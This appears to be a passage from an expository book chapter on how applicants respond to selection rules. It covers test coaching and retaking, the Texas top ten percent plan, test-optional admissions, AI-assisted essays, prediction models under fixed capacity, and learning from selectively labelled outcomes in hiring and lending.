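Estimates of how much preparing for an admissions test helps differ widely, mainly because the students who prepare are not a random sample. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) reviews the evidence, including testing companies' studies of their own free or cheap online courses.

| Evidence | Comparison | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| College Board, 2017 | Students who practised for 6 to 8 hours, with no allowance for normal progress between tests | 90 SAT points |
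| College Board, 2020 | Students who practised for at least 6 hours, against those who didn't use the course | 21 SAT points |
| ACT, Inc., non-experimental | Users of its online course | About 1 ACT point, or 20 to 30 SAT points |
| ACT, Inc., randomised trial | Students given free access, against those without it | None |

The College Board's first estimate fell by three quarters when its researchers compared users with other students, because scores usually rise between a first and second test anyway. Even the lower figure may be too high, since students who choose to practise for six hours probably differ in other ways from those who don't. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* describes this problem and cites a careful 1999 study, which estimated that commercial coaching raised scores on the maths half of the SAT by only 13 to 18 points.

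In the randomised trial, over half of the students with free access never opened the course, and those who did spent an average of 2.1 hours on it. The trial therefore shows that offering the course had no effect, but it provides little evidence about what 20 hours of work would do.

*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 experiments and quasi-experiments on many kinds of educational test. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), a modest gain that could still move an applicant past a cutoff. Nobody has rigorously studied the most expensive option, private tutoring, for which one large company charges between $175 and $364 an hour, according to Brookings. Some families can spend far more than others on preparation, but it is unclear how much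 the extra spending raises scores.

Preparation probably explains little of the large score gaps between groups. Black students who finished high school in 2023 averaged 908 on the SAT and white students 1082, a gap about eight times the College Board's later estimate of what practice adds. In a 2012 national survey, about the same share of Black and white eleventh graders had taken or prepared for a test. Differences in what students learned over many years of schooling matter more, and a college that dropped the test because of coaching would still see those differences in applicants' grades.

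Retaking a test may raise scores as much as a preparation course does. *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2019) compares students who score just below a multiple of 100 with those who score just above it. Because people like round numbers, the first group is more likely to retake the SAT. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, so a difference in their later results is probably due to the extra attempt. The 2018 working paper estimates that one retake raises the score that colleges use by 0.3 standard deviations. Retaking also increased enrolment at four-year colleges, especially among students from low-income families and underrepresented minorities. These students are less likely to retake, and closing that difference could remove up to 10% of the enrolment gap between income groups.

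Part of such a gain can come from luck. Suppose a student's score varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of 40 points, and a college counts only the best result. Taking the test twice then raises the counted score by about 23 points on average, and taking it four times raises it by about 41, even if the student learns nothing. These extra points are gaming, though nobody has done anything wrong. Averaging the results would remove this advantage and measure students who retake the test more reliably. But it would also discourage students from retaking after a bad day, and the enrolment results suggest that second attempts bring in students who would otherwise not go to college.

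### Learning or inflation

Preparation can raise a student's score by making the format familiar, by teaching tricks such as eliminating wrong answers, or by teaching more of the mathematics or vocabulary that the test covers. Learning the material is improvement and the other two are gaming, though getting used to the format, like tidying up a clumsy CV, can make the assessment more accurate. Hao and colleagues suggest that the gains reflect knowledge of the subject or skills specific to the test. They found that preparation was more effective when it taught test-taking skills, but found little evidence that practice tests and sample questions helped.

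Researchers can separate learning from score inflation by giving the same students another test for which they haven't been coached. Hu and Trenkic (2019), in *The effects of coaching and repeated test-taking on Chinese candidates' IELTS scores*, did this with 153 Chinese students at British universities who had all met the language requirement with IELTS, an English test. They then gave the students the Duolingo English Test and a C-test, in which the reader fills in the missing second halves of words. Students who had taken IELTS coaching scored lower on both tests than those who had not.

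That result alone doesn't prove inflation, because students whose English is well above the requirement don't need coaching, so the uncoached group would be stronger even if the courses taught real English. The finding on repeated attempts is stronger evidence. Among people who reached the same IELTS score, those who had needed more attempts did worse on the other tests. Luck would produce that pattern, as it did in the example of the best of several sittings, and so would learning the test without learning the language. The effects were small, and IELTS still predicted how well students did in their degrees.

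In Israel, Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998), in *The effect of coaching on the predictive validity of scholastic aptitude tests*, randomly assigned students to be coached or not, which removes the difference between people who seek coaching and people who don't. Coaching raised scores on the national university entrance test by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The test predicted the study's outcome measure equally well in both groups. Coached students did no worse on that measure than uncoached students with the same test score, whereas they should have done worse if coaching had only inflated their scores.

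The expected shortfall would have been small, though. If a test correlates with the outcome at 0.4, a purely fake gain of 0.25 standard deviations leads a college to overestimate coached students by only 0.1 standard deviations. A study would need about 1,300 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The unchanged correlation is even weaker evidence, because if coaching adds the same number of points for everyone, it doesn't change how students rank within the coached group. The two studies therefore agree that coaching has not ruined these tests as predictors, but they don't show how much of each extra point is learning.

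### Choosing a school to rank higher

Some admissions rules compare students with their classmates. In 1996 a federal court decision led Texas to end affirmative action, which gave weight to race in order to admit more students from underrepresented groups. The state responded with the top ten percent plan, which from 1998 let anyone in the top tenth of their high school class enter any public university in Texas, including the two most sought after, the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M. Students at weak schools gained most. The plan also gave good students who missed the top tenth at a strong school, such as those in the top fifth, a reason to move to a weaker one.

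Cullen, Long and Reback, in *Jockeying for Position*, looked for such moves among six successive cohorts of eighth graders, three of which chose their high schools before the plan and three after. They used the earliest cohort's test results to measure each school's strength, so that later changes in the schools could not distort the comparison. They studied the 65 districts with more than one high school. They counted a student as having an opportunity to game the rule if schools within ten miles differed by at least 20 percentage points in the student's chance of making the top tenth.

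About a third of the able students in those districts, 12,675 people in the last cohort, had such an opportunity. The researchers estimate that just over 140 of them, or 1.1%, chose a different school because of the plan. Most of the 12,675 would never have applied to either of the two leading universities, and among those likely to apply, the share was 5.2%. A 2011 version of the paper gives a figure of "as many as 25 percent", but that is the number who changed schools relative to the smaller number who would have applied and been rejected.

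The students who responded chose schools where the poverty rate was 22 percentage points higher on average, and where a score 19 percentile points lower was enough to reach the top tenth. They often stayed with their middle-school classmates at the neighbourhood school instead of transferring to a more competitive magnet school, which takes pupils from a wider area. The researchers treat their estimates as minimums because they could not see families who had moved house years earlier, and because families had little time to react to the new rule.

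Changing schools for a better class rank is gaming, though it may also do some good by spreading able students across schools. About 20% of the white students who did this pushed a Black or Hispanic student out of the top tenth, while minority students who did it almost never displaced white students. On balance, the moves slightly raised the number of white students with a guaranteed place, which worked against the purpose of the plan. So few students were involved that the overall effect was negligible in those years. The incentive grew later, when automatic admissions filled more than 80% of places at Austin.

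The plan did little to widen the range of high schools that students came from. Kalena Cortes and a co-author found that, over 18 years, the high schools that had always sent students to the two universities continued to send far more than all the others. A guaranteed place doesn't help students who don't apply, and the compulsory tests showed how many able students don't apply when the choice is left to them.

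### Effort before college

Affirmative action can influence how hard students work at school. In Coate and Loury's model, easier entry for a group can strengthen or weaken its members' reasons to qualify, depending on how good their chances already were. A 2003 Supreme Court decision allowed universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to consider race in admissions again, which let researchers test which effect is larger.

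*Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté, 2024) compared SAT scores in these states with scores in the rest of the country, where the law had not changed. It found gains for both white and minority students after the decision. In Texas school records, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Among minority students, the improvement was concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the benefit of studying.

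An incentive explains that pattern better than a general improvement in schools, which would probably have helped weaker students too. The school records are also stronger evidence than the SAT averages, which can move when different students decide to take the test, as happened in Colorado and Illinois. A change in attendance means that students behaved differently. The gain for white students is harder to explain. They may have expected more competition for a fixed number of places and worked harder to stay ahead. The results don't support the fear that easier entry makes a group stop trying, at least for a preference of this size at selective universities.

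The Supreme Court ended most use of race in admissions in 2023, so the same incentive should now work in the opposite direction. Snider (2026), in *The Impact of the 2023 Students for Fair Admissions v Harvard Decision*, found that at more selective institutions the share of Black students has since fallen and the share of white students has risen. Fewer students also receive Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income families. These changes come from how colleges select and who applies. Any effect on effort would take longer to appear, because the students in these data had done most of their schooling before the decision.

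### Making the test optional

In 2020 the pandemic closed test centres, and most colleges stopped requiring scores. Brookings reports that among colleges using the Common App, a shared online application form, the share requiring a test fell from 55% in 2019–20 to 5% in 2021–22. It stayed near that level for at least two more years. Most colleges that dropped the requirement became test-optional, meaning applicants choose whether to send a score. California's two public university systems became test-blind, meaning they ignore scores even when applicants have them.

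More people then applied to the most selective colleges. Harvard received about 57,000 applications for the class entering in 2021, up from about 40,000 the year before. Students with excellent grades could now withhold a mediocre score, and students who hadn't taken a test could apply without finding an open centre.

Colleges can also draw conclusions from whether an applicant sends a score. Suppose five applicants have scores of 1200, 1300, 1400, 1500 and 1600, and the college treats a missing score as the average of those it expects applicants to withhold. If all five withheld their scores, the college would assume 1400, so the applicants with 1500 and 1600 would do better to send theirs. The average of the remaining three is 1300, so the applicant with 1400 sends a score too. The applicant with 1300 then does the same, and only the one with 1200 has nothing to gain by sending a score.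 Real applicants don't disclose their scores this fully, partly because some have no score and partly because colleges promise not to hold a missing one against them. According to Brookings, it is unclear how committees treat a missing score, so applicants have to guess.

Dartmouth College reinstated its test requirement in 2024 after its researchers found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them get in. These applicants had probably compared their scores with the averages that Dartmouth published. The college had not told poorer applicants that it would judge a lower score in light of their circumstances. *Response to FairTest's Critique of the Recent Sacerdote et al. Research* repeats a critic's point that Dartmouth had published its averages. That paper defends the Dartmouth research and comes from the National Test Prep Association, a trade body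 whose members profit from testing.

Suppose two applicants each score 1420 and are applying to a test-optional college that publishes an average of 1500. One attends a private school where 1420 is ordinary, and the other attends a rural school where the usual score is 1000. Both withhold their scores. The first is probably right to do so, but the second has hidden the strongest evidence in the application. The college could have prevented this by publishing how it reads scores in light of the applicant's school. This would carry little risk of gaming, because applicants can't easily change schools in their final year.

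The research compares applicants from 2017 and 2018 with those from 2021 and 2022, leaving out the two years the pandemic disrupted most. Critics reply that the pandemic still affected applicants in 2021 and 2022. This objection matters more for claims about how the whole pool changed than for those about withheld scores, because withholding a helpful score is a mistake in any year. The bigger limit is that the research covers only Dartmouth, a small and very selective college.

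Studies of whether optional tests make colleges more diverse use data from before the pandemic to avoid its effects. One cited by Brookings found 3% to 4% more students with Pell Grants and 10% to 12% more from underrepresented minorities, while another found no change. The colleges studied dropped the requirement while most others kept it, so they may have drawn applicants with low scores away from other colleges. That advantage disappears once nearly every college makes tests optional.

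### Students who arrive unprepared

The University of California, San Diego, which belongs to a test-blind system, reported in November 2025 that about one in eight of its new students had mathematics skills below high-school level. The number of such students had grown nearly thirtyfold in five years. The report attributes the increase to the pandemic, the end of testing, inflated school grades and more admissions from schools with few resources.

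Timing can't separate the first two, because the university dropped the test in the same period in which schools closed. The damage from closures also shows up late. Students who entered in 2025 were in seventh grade when their schools shut, an age when pupils learn the fractions and basic algebra that later courses depend on. The numbers could therefore keep rising for years without any further change in admissions.

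A comparison with a similar university that kept its test would help. The figures here are invented.

| Share of new students who are unprepared | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| University that kept the test | 2% | 5% |
| University that dropped the test | 2% | 12% |

On these figures, the pandemic and other factors common to both universities account for 3 points of the rise, and dropping the test accounts for the other 7. Grade inflation contributes to both parts. If a teacher gives an A to a student who can't solve a simple equation, a university that requires a test can detect the problem, while one that doesn't admits the student. Inflated grades therefore do more harm where the test is gone, so their share of the rise isn't fixed.

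Applicants complicate the comparison too, because they can choose between the two universities. Students with good grades and poor scores have a reason to apply to the one without the test instead. Some of the 7-point rise would then come from students moving between pools, and the rise at each university might be smaller if every university dropped its test. The comparison is also hard to make in practice when only about 5% of colleges still require scores, since those few are unlikely to resemble the rest.

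The university could use its own records to answer the narrower question of whether new students with the same high-school grades in the same courses do worse each year on its mathematics placement test. If they do, the university can infer less from a grade than it used to, whatever the cause. Who the university admits would affect the results, but coaching would hardly matter, because students take the test after they have been admitted.

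According to Brookings, most colleges were still test-optional in July 2025, although some had brought back their test requirements. Those colleges now have a different applicant pool than they did in 2019, because some applicants have stopped preparing for tests and others will apply only where they don't need a score.

### Essays and AI

When colleges give tests less weight, they rely more on the rest of the application, including a personal essay that students write at home. Essays were never secure evidence of a student's own writing, because parents and paid consultants could help. Language models now offer similar help to everyone at almost no cost. As with the freelancers' job proposals, a well-written essay now reveals less about its author. The students who lose most are good writers who couldn't have afforded a consultant.

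Colleges have responded in opposite ways. Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical rating in 2024, citing both AI and consultants, though its staff still read them to learn about the applicant. This is close to Frankel and Kartik's advice on data that people can manipulate. Virginia Tech instead introduced an AI model in 2025 to score essays alongside a human reader. If the two scores are far apart, a second person reads the essay.

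Applicants can ask a language model for an essay in whatever style they think the scoring model rewards. A human reader scoring alongside the model offers some protection, but only if the two have different weaknesses. If both like fluent prose, they will agree on the same polished essays, and nobody will call in the second reader. A college could check by asking a sample of admitted students to write a short essay under supervision and comparing it with the one they submitted.

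### Predicting decisions when places are limited

Some models predict whether an applicant will be admitted, rather than what grades they will later earn. Applicants use them to estimate their chances, and at least one very selective American college uses one to sort applications before people read them. When the number of places is fixed, these predictions can go wrong even if no one tries to game the system and the college never changes its admission rule.

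Suppose a school has 100 places and 200 applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100. It admits everyone above 80, and a model trained on these decisions learns to predict admission for anyone above 80. The next year a website publishes the model's predictions, and 80 more students with scores between 80 and 100 apply. Now 180 applicants are above 80, so the cutoff rises to about 89. The model wrongly predicts admission for 80 people because its own predictions attracted more applicants. This prediction makes itself false, the reverse of the self-confirming beliefs described earlier.

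In *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) work out when a model still works despite such changes, using two numbers that describe a selection rule. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one more person applies. Variability is the number of different people who could lose their place to a single newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is.

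A school that admits the applicants with the highest scores has an instability of 1, because a strong newcomer displaces one person. Its variability is also 1, because that person is always the lowest scorer admitted. If the school gives half its places to the best English scores and half to the best maths scores, the variability is 2, because a newcomer who is good at English displaces a different person than a newcomer who is good at maths. Instability is higher when a school builds teams. Suppose a music department wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but has run out of cellists, so it has rejected a violinist and filled the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department admits the cellist and the violinist and drops two bassists, which changes the results of three existing applicants.

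The researchers prove that a model with a fixed cutoff can represent only rules with an instability of 0, and that no rule with a fixed number of places meets that condition. A model that ranks the current applicants and takes the top 100 would get the example above right. It can represent all rules based on a single ranking, and only those. The remaining errors come from scoring each applicant without considering the rest of the pool, so more data of the same kind would not fix them.

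Researchers used New York City's high schools, which publish their selection rules, to test how models trained on one year's admissions results perform as the applicants change. About 58,000 students applied in each of 2021 and 2022. For 199 school programmes, the researchers applied the 2022 rules to both years' applicants, so that only the applicants differed. They trained models on the 2021 results and tested them on pools in which they replaced 2021 applicants with 2022 ones, a tenth at a time.

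The models' accuracy fell as the pool changed, even for the 2021 students they had trained on, whose records were the same but who now faced different competitors. Accuracy barely fell for programmes that used a single ranking, but it fell more for those that combined several, for instance to admit a mix of students with low, medium and high grades. The setting favoured prediction because the models had all the information that the rules used and nobody changed their behaviour. Errors would probably be larger for a college with a less formal process, or for an employer.

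New York's tool for families avoids the problem by running the schools' actual rules on an assumed set of applicants instead of using a trained model. It tells each student only whether their chance is low, medium or high. This works because the rules are public and exact, whereas no one can simulate a committee that reads essays. But the forecast depends on the assumed applicants, and families who see a "high" chance may apply in greater numbers than the city expected. To keep the tool accurate, the city would have to estimate how many people respond to it and include them in the next year's pool.

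## Outcomes that are never seen

The researchers who tested models on New York's high schools could check every prediction, because every applicant either got a place or didn't. A gatekeeper that predicts how well people will perform can't do this, because it has outcomes only for the people it accepted, not for those it rejected or those who never applied. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and data with outcomes only for accepted people "selective labels".

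*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical researchers had been studying a related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, nobody learns how many of the others have the disease.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing outcome. Some outcomes exist but remain hidden, like an untested patient's disease, which a later test could still find. Others never happen. A rejected applicant never does the job, so the firm can only estimate how well they would have done it.

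### Three gaps in a firm's records

When nobody responds to the screener in the earlier four-case table, it passes 440 of 1,000 applicants, and 320 of them are qualified. The firm can calculate the screener's precision, 73%, from those 440 people. It can't tell that 80 of the 560 people it rejected were qualified too. From its records, that number could be anything from 0 to 560, so the screener's accuracy, which is actually 80%, could be anywhere from 32% to 88%.

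Some developers fill this gap by counting every rejected applicant as unqualified. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe this as a common way to train hiring algorithms. The firm in the example would then believe its accuracy was 88% and train its next model to reject people like the 80.

In the withdrawal case, 100 qualified people decide not to apply. The firm has CVs from the people it rejected, but it has nothing from these 100, so it can't tell from its records that they exist.

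Outcomes also arrive late. By the time the firm can tell gaming from improvement, it may have changed its model, with new applicants responding to the new one. Delay also slows retraining. The university that needed 44 years to get close to a stable model would need 132 years if each year's outcomes arrived two years later.

A firm can measure the share of each group that passes from its own decisions, without knowing any outcomes. To measure the share of qualified people who pass, it has to know which of the people it rejected were qualified. If it looks only at the people it accepted, the share is always 100%.

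### Retraining on accepted people alone

The convergence theorem for retraining assumes that the gatekeeper sees everyone's outcomes after each round. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show what can happen when it doesn't, using an example in which the model has no effect on the population.

Suppose there are 100 applicants, all of whom would succeed. Ten look strong on paper (x = 1) and 90 look weak (x = −1). The model has a single setting, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum of, say, 3. It predicts a chance of success of 1/(1 + e^−θ) for the strong-looking group and 1/(1 + e^θ) for the weak-looking group, so raising one group's prediction lowers the other's. Anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50% passes.

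Training the gatekeeper on all 100 outcomes would set θ to 0. It would then predict a 50% chance of success for everyone, and everyone would pass. If θ starts even slightly above 0, only the ten strong-looking people pass. All ten succeed, so retraining on their outcomes pushes θ to its maximum. The table measures error by log loss, which is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. The last row uses the robust method explained below.

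| Training data | θ | Prediction for the 10 | Prediction for the 90 | People who pass | Error on those who pass | Error on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's outcomes | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Accepted people only | 3 | 95% | 5% | 10 | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| Accepted people, plus a worst case for the rest | 0.105 | 53% | 47% | 10 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

In the second row, the model looks almost perfect in the gatekeeper's own data, although it is wrong about 90 of 100 people. With a high enough maximum, the final θ could be any distance from 0. The example is extreme because everyone is qualified and the model is too crude to rate both groups highly. A more flexible model could rate both highly, but the outcomes of the ten would not lead it to do so.

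### Preparing for the worst case

A gatekeeper still has the applications of the people it rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues use them to set a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each rejected person's chance of success. Suppose the model gives a rejected applicant a 30% chance, and the true chance lies between 10% and 40%. The expected error is 0.44 if the true chance is 10% and 0.70 if it is 40%. It changes in a straight line between the two, so the worst case is always at one of the limits. Their worst-case loss is a smooth formula that is always somewhat above the larger of the two values:

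worst-case loss = ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)).

Here ℓ₀ is the model's loss if the person would fail, and Δ is its loss if the person would succeed, minus ℓ₀. In each round of robust retraining, the gatekeeper adds up the actual loss on the people it accepted and the worst-case loss on those it rejected, and chooses the model with the lowest total.

In the two-group example, a gatekeeper that knows nothing about the 90 sets their limits at 0% and 100%. Robust retraining then gives θ = 0.105, close to the stable value of 0. But the 90 have a predicted chance of 47%, so they still miss the cutoff. A model can have settings close to the stable model's and still make very different decisions. If the gatekeeper also knew that the two groups' chances differed by at most 30 percentage points, the lower limit for the 90 would be 70%. Robust retraining would then reach θ = 0, and everyone would pass.

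Valdrighi and colleagues prove a limit on how far robust retraining can end up from the stable model. Let η = εβ/γ be the factor by which full retraining shrinks this distance in each round, and let κ be the most that missing outcomes can shift the result of one round. Each round of robust retraining multiplies the old distance by η and adds at most κ, so in the long run the distance is at most κ + ηκ + η²κ + ... = κ/(1 − η). If κ is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 when η is 0.5 and 1 when η is 0.9. They prove that robust retraining eventually stays within this distance, but not that it settles on a single model.

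κ grows with the share of people the gatekeeper rejects and with the gap between the two limits. To narrow the gap, the gatekeeper has to assume that similar applicants have similar chances. Suppose the chance of success changes by at most 2 percentage points per exam mark, and 60% of the people accepted with a mark of 70 succeed. Someone with 65 then has a chance between 50% and 70%. For someone with 40, the limits are 0% and 100%, so the assumption says nothing. The method is therefore most informative just below the cutoff.

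The gatekeeper can't estimate this rate of change from the people it accepted, because two populations could match above the cutoff and differ below it. Either an expert has to supply the figure, or the gatekeeper has to accept some people at random and estimate it from them.

### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated loans, using American credit scores from earlier studies of fairness in lending. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied, and the lender accepted those it gave at least a 50% chance of repaying. Its training penalised differences between the average scores it gave Black and white applicants. After each round, credit scores rose for people who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others. The change was larger when the lender's prediction was higher.

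Robust retraining, given the correct rate of change, ended 0.212 from the stable model. Its performative risk was 0.336, close to that of a lender that sees everyone's outcomes. The other methods ended further away. Training on three rounds of accepted borrowers instead of one made almost no difference, because all three rounds left out the same kind of people.

| Rate of change that the lender assumed | Distance from the stable model |
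|---|---|
| Correct | 0.212 |
| 50% too high | 0.282 |
| 50% too low | 0.159 |
| Estimated from 2,000 random acceptances (almost twice the true rate) | 0.363 |

The figure that was too low gave the best result, but using it was risky, because narrower limits may exclude the true chance and the proof then no longer applies. Performative risk barely changed across the four rows. When borrowers responded more strongly, an existing method that fills in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions matched the error of the fully informed lender, even though its settings were further from the stable model than the new method's. Being closer to the stable model therefore doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. The simulation also assumes that everybody applies in every round.

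### Why a good test can look weak

Missing outcomes can also make a useful test look useless, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose equal numbers of applicants score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on an entrance exam, and each student's final mark is 40 plus half the exam score, plus or minus 10 for luck. If a college admitted everyone, the correlation between exam score and final mark would be 0.65.

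The college admits only those who scored 80 or 90, and among them the correlation between exam score and final mark is 0.24. Ten more points on the exam still go with five more final marks, but the admitted students' scores are so similar that luck accounts for 94% of the variation in their marks. If the college concluded that the exam was worthless and admitted people at random, its average final mark would fall from 82.5 to 72.5.

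The US Army Air Forces measured this effect during the Second World War. In 1943 they sent 1,143 men into pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. Among 1,036 of them, the correlation between the aptitude score and success in training was 0.64. Among the 136 of these who would have met the much stricter standards in force at the end of the war, it was 0.18. For a test of mechanical principles, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.03.

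Researchers can correct for range restriction if they know how widely all applicants' scores vary. In the exam example, the standard formula turns 0.24 back into 0.65. But Rothstein explains in *Admissions Bias* that such corrections work only when the exam is the sole basis for selection. Colleges usually also consider grades, essays and references, and students admitted with low scores are often outstanding in some other way. They therefore do better than typical low scorers would, which makes the exam look even weaker. Even when the exam is the only criterion, the corrections can't reliably show how much it adds to other information, such as school grades.

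Range restriction can also differ between groups, so a test may seem to predict less well for one group because that group's admitted members have more similar scores. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* adjusts for this with data on 363,004 students at 107 American institutions. It also adjusts for students' choice of courses, since high grades are easier to earn in some courses than in others. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues find that even at highly selective colleges, where range restriction should be severe, test scores provide information about academic preparation that the rest of the application doesn't.

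### Accepting some people at random

The most direct way to learn about people below the cutoff is to accept some of them. If the firm in the four-case table hired 56 of its 560 rejected applicants at random, about 8 would be qualified and 48 unqualified. The firm would estimate that 14% of those it rejects are qualified, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The true number of qualified people among the 560 could then plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 130, a much narrower range than the 0 to 560 possible without the sample.

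The 48 unqualified people may give up other work for a job they will probably lose. If the number of places is fixed, the firm must also turn away 56 people who passed the screener, about 41 of them qualified. It ends up with about 33 fewer qualified hires, although it does hire 8 qualified people it would otherwise have rejected. The firm could reduce the harm by drawing only from people just below the cutoff, but it would then learn nothing about those further down.

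The wartime experiment had a similar drawback. Only 265 of the 1,143 men became pilots, and the other 878 left training before finishing. Lending to rejected applicants at random would leave many of them with a default on their record, since only about one in five rejected applicants in Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation would have repaid.

### A bonus for unfamiliar applicants

Li and colleagues propose a more selective way to explore. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the predicted chance that a candidate will get the job, and the bonus is larger for people with characteristics that are rare in the firm's data. Suppose the firm has interviewed 2,500 people and recorded only whether each had a theatre degree. Their formula gives a theatre graduate a bonus of 12 percentage points if 250 of the 2,500 had the degree and 39 points if only 25 did. In the second case, a theatre graduate with a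 predicted chance of 5% would rank above a typical candidate with 30%. As the firm interviews more theatre graduates, the bonus shrinks, and they stay near the top only if they do well.

They tested this on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés. The table compares the recruiters' choices in 2018 and early 2019 with those of an ordinary predictive model and of the model with a bonus.

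| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The model with the bonus yields about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, but both do far better than the recruiters. Some applicants with familiar backgrounds lose interviews. For example, the share of interviewees who are Asian falls from 57% to 43%. An unsuccessful candidate loses a few hours instead of a job, so exploring at the interview stage is much less harmful to applicants than hiring at random. The bonus also raised the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees when the model wasn't given race, ethnicity or gender.

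The two estimates depend on how Li and colleagues handled selective labels. The company never interviewed many of the people the models selected, so the researchers inferred their results from similar people it did interview. The models could also learn only from candidates recruiters had interviewed. If the bonus model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only the best five, it would then overestimate the other 45. A live trial would avoid this problem.

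The outcome is also whether the company decided to hire the candidate and the candidate accepted. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few of the people hired, so the study gives little evidence of how well the chosen candidates would do the work. In an extension that simulated changes in applicant quality, Li and colleagues found that models that explore learn about the changes more effectively, which would help a gatekeeper whose applicants respond to it.

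### Strict and lenient reviewers

Some firms can already observe some of the missing outcomes because their human reviewers disagree. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) studies how much firms can learn from such disagreements. Suppose a firm randomly assigns 1,000 similar applicants to each of two reviewers. The lenient one, who sorts people like the screener in the four-case table, passes 320 qualified and 120 unqualified people. The strict one passes 280 qualified and 60 unqualified people. If the lenient reviewer would pass everyone the strict one passes, then only the lenient reviewer would accept the other 100 people, 40 of whom are qualified. The firm learns that the strict reviewer misses at least 40 qualified people, but it still has no outcomes for the 560 people whom both would reject.

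At the company that Li and colleagues studied, a reviewer at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th percentile. Applicants passed by strict reviewers were no more likely to get the job than those passed by lenient reviewers, so strictness didn't produce better candidates. This also supports the estimates in the table, which would be too high if recruiters could spot good candidates in ways that the data didn't capture.

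This method requires nothing new from applicants, although their chances depend on which reviewer they happen to get. A firm that replaces its reviewers with one model and one cutoff treats people more consistently but loses this source of evidence.

Agreement among reviewers can also help fill in missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. Those corrections usually estimate rejected people's outcomes from those of similar accepted people, and below a fixed cutoff there may be no similar accepted people. The paper proposes drawing extra evidence about the missing outcomes from cases in which experts consistently make the same decision.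 This is risky in hiring, where reviewers may share a prejudice, and at the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences were almost no help in predicting who would be hired.

Methods that set limits on unseen outcomes, such as robust retraining, do not experiment on anyone. But they harm qualified people who remain rejected, like the 90 in the two-group example, because the gatekeeper never accepts them and so never learns that it was wrong.

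### People who never applied

All these methods start from the applications a gatekeeper receives. In the withdrawal case, a firm that hired a random tenth of its rejected applicants would estimate, correctly on average, that a third of its 900 applicants were qualified. It would learn nothing about the 100 qualified people who stayed away. An exploration bonus can raise the score of an unusual application only if someone submits it, and different reviewers still read the same applications. Robust retraining needs the rejected applicants' details, but a firm has no such details for people who never applied and doesn't even know how many there are. Even the Army Air Forces' experiment covered only men who had applied to fly, and its organisers noted that these men were not typical of men of military age.

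Random acceptance could discourage people from applying. In the model of Horowitz and colleagues, a group applies only if the gatekeeper's precision is at least as high as the burden of the next stage, measured as a share of the job's value. Passing 56 randomly chosen rejected applicants would lower the firm's precision from 73% to 66%. If the burden were 0.7, the whole group would stop applying.

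A gatekeeper needs information from outside its own records to find out who is missing. Colorado and Illinois got such information about students who would otherwise have skipped the ACT when they made the test compulsory. Even with those scores, nobody could observe how students who never enrolled at a selective college would have done there.

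## How to evaluate a system whose applicants respond to it

A firm choosing a screener will usually backtest it first, which means running it on past applicants to see whether it would have picked the ones who did well. The firm doesn't know how some of those applicants would have turned out, which weakens the test. Even if it did, the backtest would describe a different population from the one the new screener will assess, because applicants will respond to the screener.

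The firm wants good results from future applicants, who will know or guess how it selects. The people in the backtest responded to an earlier rule or to none. In the four-case table, applicants' responses changed one screener's precision from 73% to between 60% and 83%.

A backtest can also rank screeners in the wrong order, because applicants respond differently to different screeners. A screener that looks for phrases in a CV will probably lose more precision once applicants adapt than one that scores a supervised work sample. If every screener lost 12 points, a backtest would overstate their precision equally and still pick the best one.

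The firm therefore has to compare screeners by their results on the population that each one produces. Error on that population, called the performative risk, is only one of those results. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. When the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, so an evaluation based on accuracy alone would give the system a lower score for succeeding.

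### A field experiment in Kenya

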